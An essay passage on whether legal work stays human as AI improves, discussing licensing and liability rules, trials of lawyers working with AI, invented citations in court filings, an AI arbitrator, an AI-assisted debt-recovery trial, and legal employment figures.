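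To find out whether people keep doing the work, researchers have to observe law offices and courts and record who writes the draft, who decides, who signs, and how often the signer changes anything.

The inference from what machines can do to who will do the work is weak. Rules or customs can keep work human after machines have caught up, and clients who can't afford a lawyer may accept a mediocre substitute while machines are still worse. Suppose that software gives the baker slightly worse advice than a good solicitor would, for £50 instead of £1,500. If the alternative is no advice at all, she will probably buy it. Employment in law is therefore very weak evidence of whether judgment resists automation, and test scores are weak evidence of what will happen to employment.

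### What keeps work human

Licensing is the most obvious barrier to automation. American states forbid practising law without a licence, and courts have had to decide whether software breaks that rule. According to Remus and Levy, the courts ask whether a program that produces wills or divorce papers is more like a scrivener, who writes down what the customer dictates, or an adviser, who helps choose and complete the right form. Both comparisons fit, because the customer types in the facts but the program's rules set which questions it asks. The courts' answer determines what may be sold to the public, regardless of the quality of the wills.

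Liability requires a person who will answer for mistakes. The Law Society of Ontario, which regulates the province's lawyers, expects a human to verify AI output independently, according to Canadian Lawyer. A regulator could keep that rule even if the software made fewer mistakes than the person checking it.

The right to appeal also favours human judges, but less firmly, because a model can write the reasons an appeal court needs to examine. Eric Posner, who ran the experiments on judges with Saran, still wants a human to make the close calls so that people can argue with the decision. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 similarly states in its preamble that final judicial decisions "must remain a human-driven activity". Because this is a principle about who should judge, benchmark results could not refute it.

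Public acceptance may be the strongest barrier for the highest courts. In 2026 Adam Unikowsky, a lawyer who had used Claude to simulate a Supreme Court argument, appeared before the Court in a case about arbitration. The Volokh Conspiracy reports that Justice Alito asked him whether the Court should let Claude decide the case. The courtroom laughed and Unikowsky said no, and nobody there seems to have thought the answer depended on how well Claude would do.

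### What a human reviewer adds

Many of these rules assume that a person who checks a machine's work improves it. Trials with law students give some evidence on this. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz and colleagues, 2025), upper-level students did six legal tasks with Vincent AI, a legal research product, with OpenAI's o1-preview, or with no AI. Students who used either tool generally did better work. They were also more productive on five of the six tasks, by 38% to 115% with Vincent AI and by 34% to 140% with o1-preview, with especially large gains on complex tasks such as drafting a persuasive letter.

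The students who used o1-preview also included some invented material in their work. Those who used Vincent AI, which draws on a legal database, included about as much as students working without AI. Newer models have long since replaced both tools.

This is good evidence that AI helps students, but the trial had no condition in which the AI worked alone, so it doesn't show that students improve on what AI does by itself. In an earlier experiment, *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis*, Choi and Schwarcz (2023) gave law school exams to students with and without GPT-4, and also graded exams that GPT-4 had written alone. Help from GPT-4 raised scores on multiple-choice questions but not on complex essays. Weak students gained a great deal, and the strongest did worse. With the best instructions, GPT-4 alone scored higher than the average student, with or without its help.

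Research outside law points the same way. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better. If that holds in law, human review is worth most while experts outperform AI, and could introduce errors once AI outperforms them. However, results from law students may not apply to experienced partners, and no trial has compared AI drafts reviewed by a partner with the same drafts left unreviewed.

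Invented citations get past review even though checking that a cited case exists takes only a lookup, which is much simpler than judgment. The Laboratory's review of 2025 counted 916 documented filings with citations that AI had made up, well above the roughly 370 reported cases mentioned in Vals AI's research study that October. The problem also affected two federal judges. Canadian Lawyer reported in June 2026 that Canadian courts and tribunals alone had issued more than 150 rulings on invented citations and arguments. The large American firm Sullivan & Cromwell admitted to a bankruptcy court that a filing contained several AI errors, and a London court reprimanded Pinsent Masons over letters that twice misquoted insolvency law.

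These counts can't give an error rate because they include only the cases that someone caught, and nobody knows how many filings used AI without trouble. Many of the filers also had no lawyer. But the cases involving big firms cast doubt on the idea that a professional's signature guarantees careful review.

### An AI arbitrator

In arbitration, the parties agree to let someone other than a court decide their dispute. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association and its international arm (AAA-ICDR, 2025) launched an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that can be decided on documents alone. Suppose the landlord finally has the baker's roof repaired and then refuses to pay the roofer's last invoice. The case would fit if the contract, photographs and emails were enough to decide it, but probably not if the outcome depended on a conversation on the scaffolding.

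Both sides have to choose the AAA-ICDR's AI arbitrator, or the case follows the ordinary procedure. According to Mayer Brown (2025), the system summarises the submissions, and each party comments on whether the system has understood the case. The system then drafts an award, and a human arbitrator reviews the reasoning and changes the outcome if necessary. The human signs the award and stays responsible for it (Troutman Pepper Locke, *The AI Arbitrator*). The model was trained on more than 1,500 construction awards (Mondaq, *The AAA-ICDR's AI Arbitrator*).

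The comment stage improves on much human judging, because losing parties often suspect that the arbitrator never grasped their argument. Alvarez & Marsal (2026) cite projected savings of 20% to 35% in time and 30% to 50% in cost. In May 2026, KJK's *AAA-ICDR Introduces AI Arbitrator* (2026) still described the tool as limited to a narrow set of cases, and no public count of its awards seems to exist.

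The most useful number would be how often the human arbitrator changes the result, since the official description would be that a human decides, whatever the rate. If arbitrators reverse one draft in five, they are still deciding cases. If they reverse one in five hundred, either the drafts are excellent or the arbitrators have stopped checking them, and finding out which would require a second panel to decide the same cases without the drafts.

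### Garfield AI's day in court

Garfield AI is an English law firm that uses software to recover debts of up to £10,000. The Solicitors Regulation Authority licensed it in May 2025. In June 2026 it won its first trial, for Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance consultant whose client owed her £7,000.

Taquidir used the software for all the legal work before trial. Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm* lists the letter demanding payment, the formal claim, the response to the defendant's counterclaim, four witness statements and the bundle of documents for the judge. Bar & Bench's *In a first, AI law firm helps HR consultant win trial* reports that the software cost her about £400. The defendant had solicitors and a barrister.

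People did the rest of the work. Philip Young, the firm's founder and a former City litigator, asked a barristers' chambers for names. Taquidir picked a junior barrister, Dominic Li, who argued the case and cross-examined the witnesses at a three-hour hearing. Solicitors Journal's *AI lawyer achieves historic court win* gives the date as May 14. The judge took time to consider, then awarded the full sum and dismissed the counterclaim.

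According to Li, the case depended on whether an oral agreement existed and what its terms were, so a human judge had to decide whom to believe after a human barrister had questioned the witnesses. The software chose what to plead and how to answer a counterclaim, which takes more judgment than filling in a form. Its contribution to the win cannot be determined, because the judgment is unpublished, as Law Gazette notes, and a claimant with a sound case might have won with worse papers. More than 600 claims have started on the platform, but most of the disputes settled before trial, so one win is limited evidence of how well the software does in court.

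The cost matters more for forecasts. Young says Taquidir couldn't afford lawyers and that the case would not have existed without Garfield. If so, the software took no work from a solicitor and created some for the defendant's lawyers and for Li. Remus and Levy had anticipated this. They thought software would reduce demand for lawyers in routine matters like wills, but that in disputes, where each side's effort depends partly on the other's, lawyers could use the time saved to fight harder.

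### More lawyers and many more paralegals

American legal employment has moved in the opposite direction from the popular reading of Frey and Osborne. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 728,000 lawyers and 256,000 paralegals and legal assistants in 2010, the year of the jobs data Frey and Osborne used. By 2024 it counted about 865,000 lawyers, an increase of 19%, and 376,000 paralegals, an increase of nearly half, although Frey and Osborne had put paralegals' probability of automation at 0.94.

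This counts against anyone who used the estimate of what computers could do to predict that jobs would disappear within a decade, but it doesn't refute the estimate itself. Software may have taken over much of what a paralegal did in 2010 while firms employed more paralegals to do other work, or gave them work that expensive junior lawyers used to do. The figures also end before the models of 2025 and 2026 had much time to affect hiring, so they are weak evidence about the next ten years.

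### Institutions or capability

In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and that its abilities will keep improving quickly. They argue that the speed of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

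Law is a good case for these forecasts. Remus and Levy gave several reasons why law firms adopt technology slowly, including that firms billing by the hour earn less when work goes faster and that partners pay for new software out of their own profits. The Laboratory's review found that adoption in the American legal field rose only from 14% to 26% in a year when models improved greatly. The AI arbitrator started with documents-only disputes between two parties, although the same models can read much more complicated files.

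But some of the delay may be a reasonable response to the models' errors. A firm that holds back because of invented citations is reacting to a limit on the models' capability, and if Lecocq's forecast is right, resistance would fade once their conclusions became reliable. Institutions can also move quickly when someone wants them to. England's regulator licensed a firm whose service is software, and two parties can agree to arbitration without a new statute. Clients can press law firms to automate too, since a company's own legal department has no reason to protect billable hours.

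Rules may also preserve the human role in name only. If an arbitrator signs machine-written drafts and hardly ever changes them, the machine is doing the judging. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's view would then be wrong about who does the work, even though a person still holds the job.

Comparing places with the same models but different rules would help separate the two explanations. England has licensed Garfield, while Canada has licensed no equivalent. If software-drafted papers become common in English small claims over the next few years but not in Canadian ones, the rules were holding the technology back. If Canadians use general chatbots to write the same papers themselves, the licence mattered less than it seemed.
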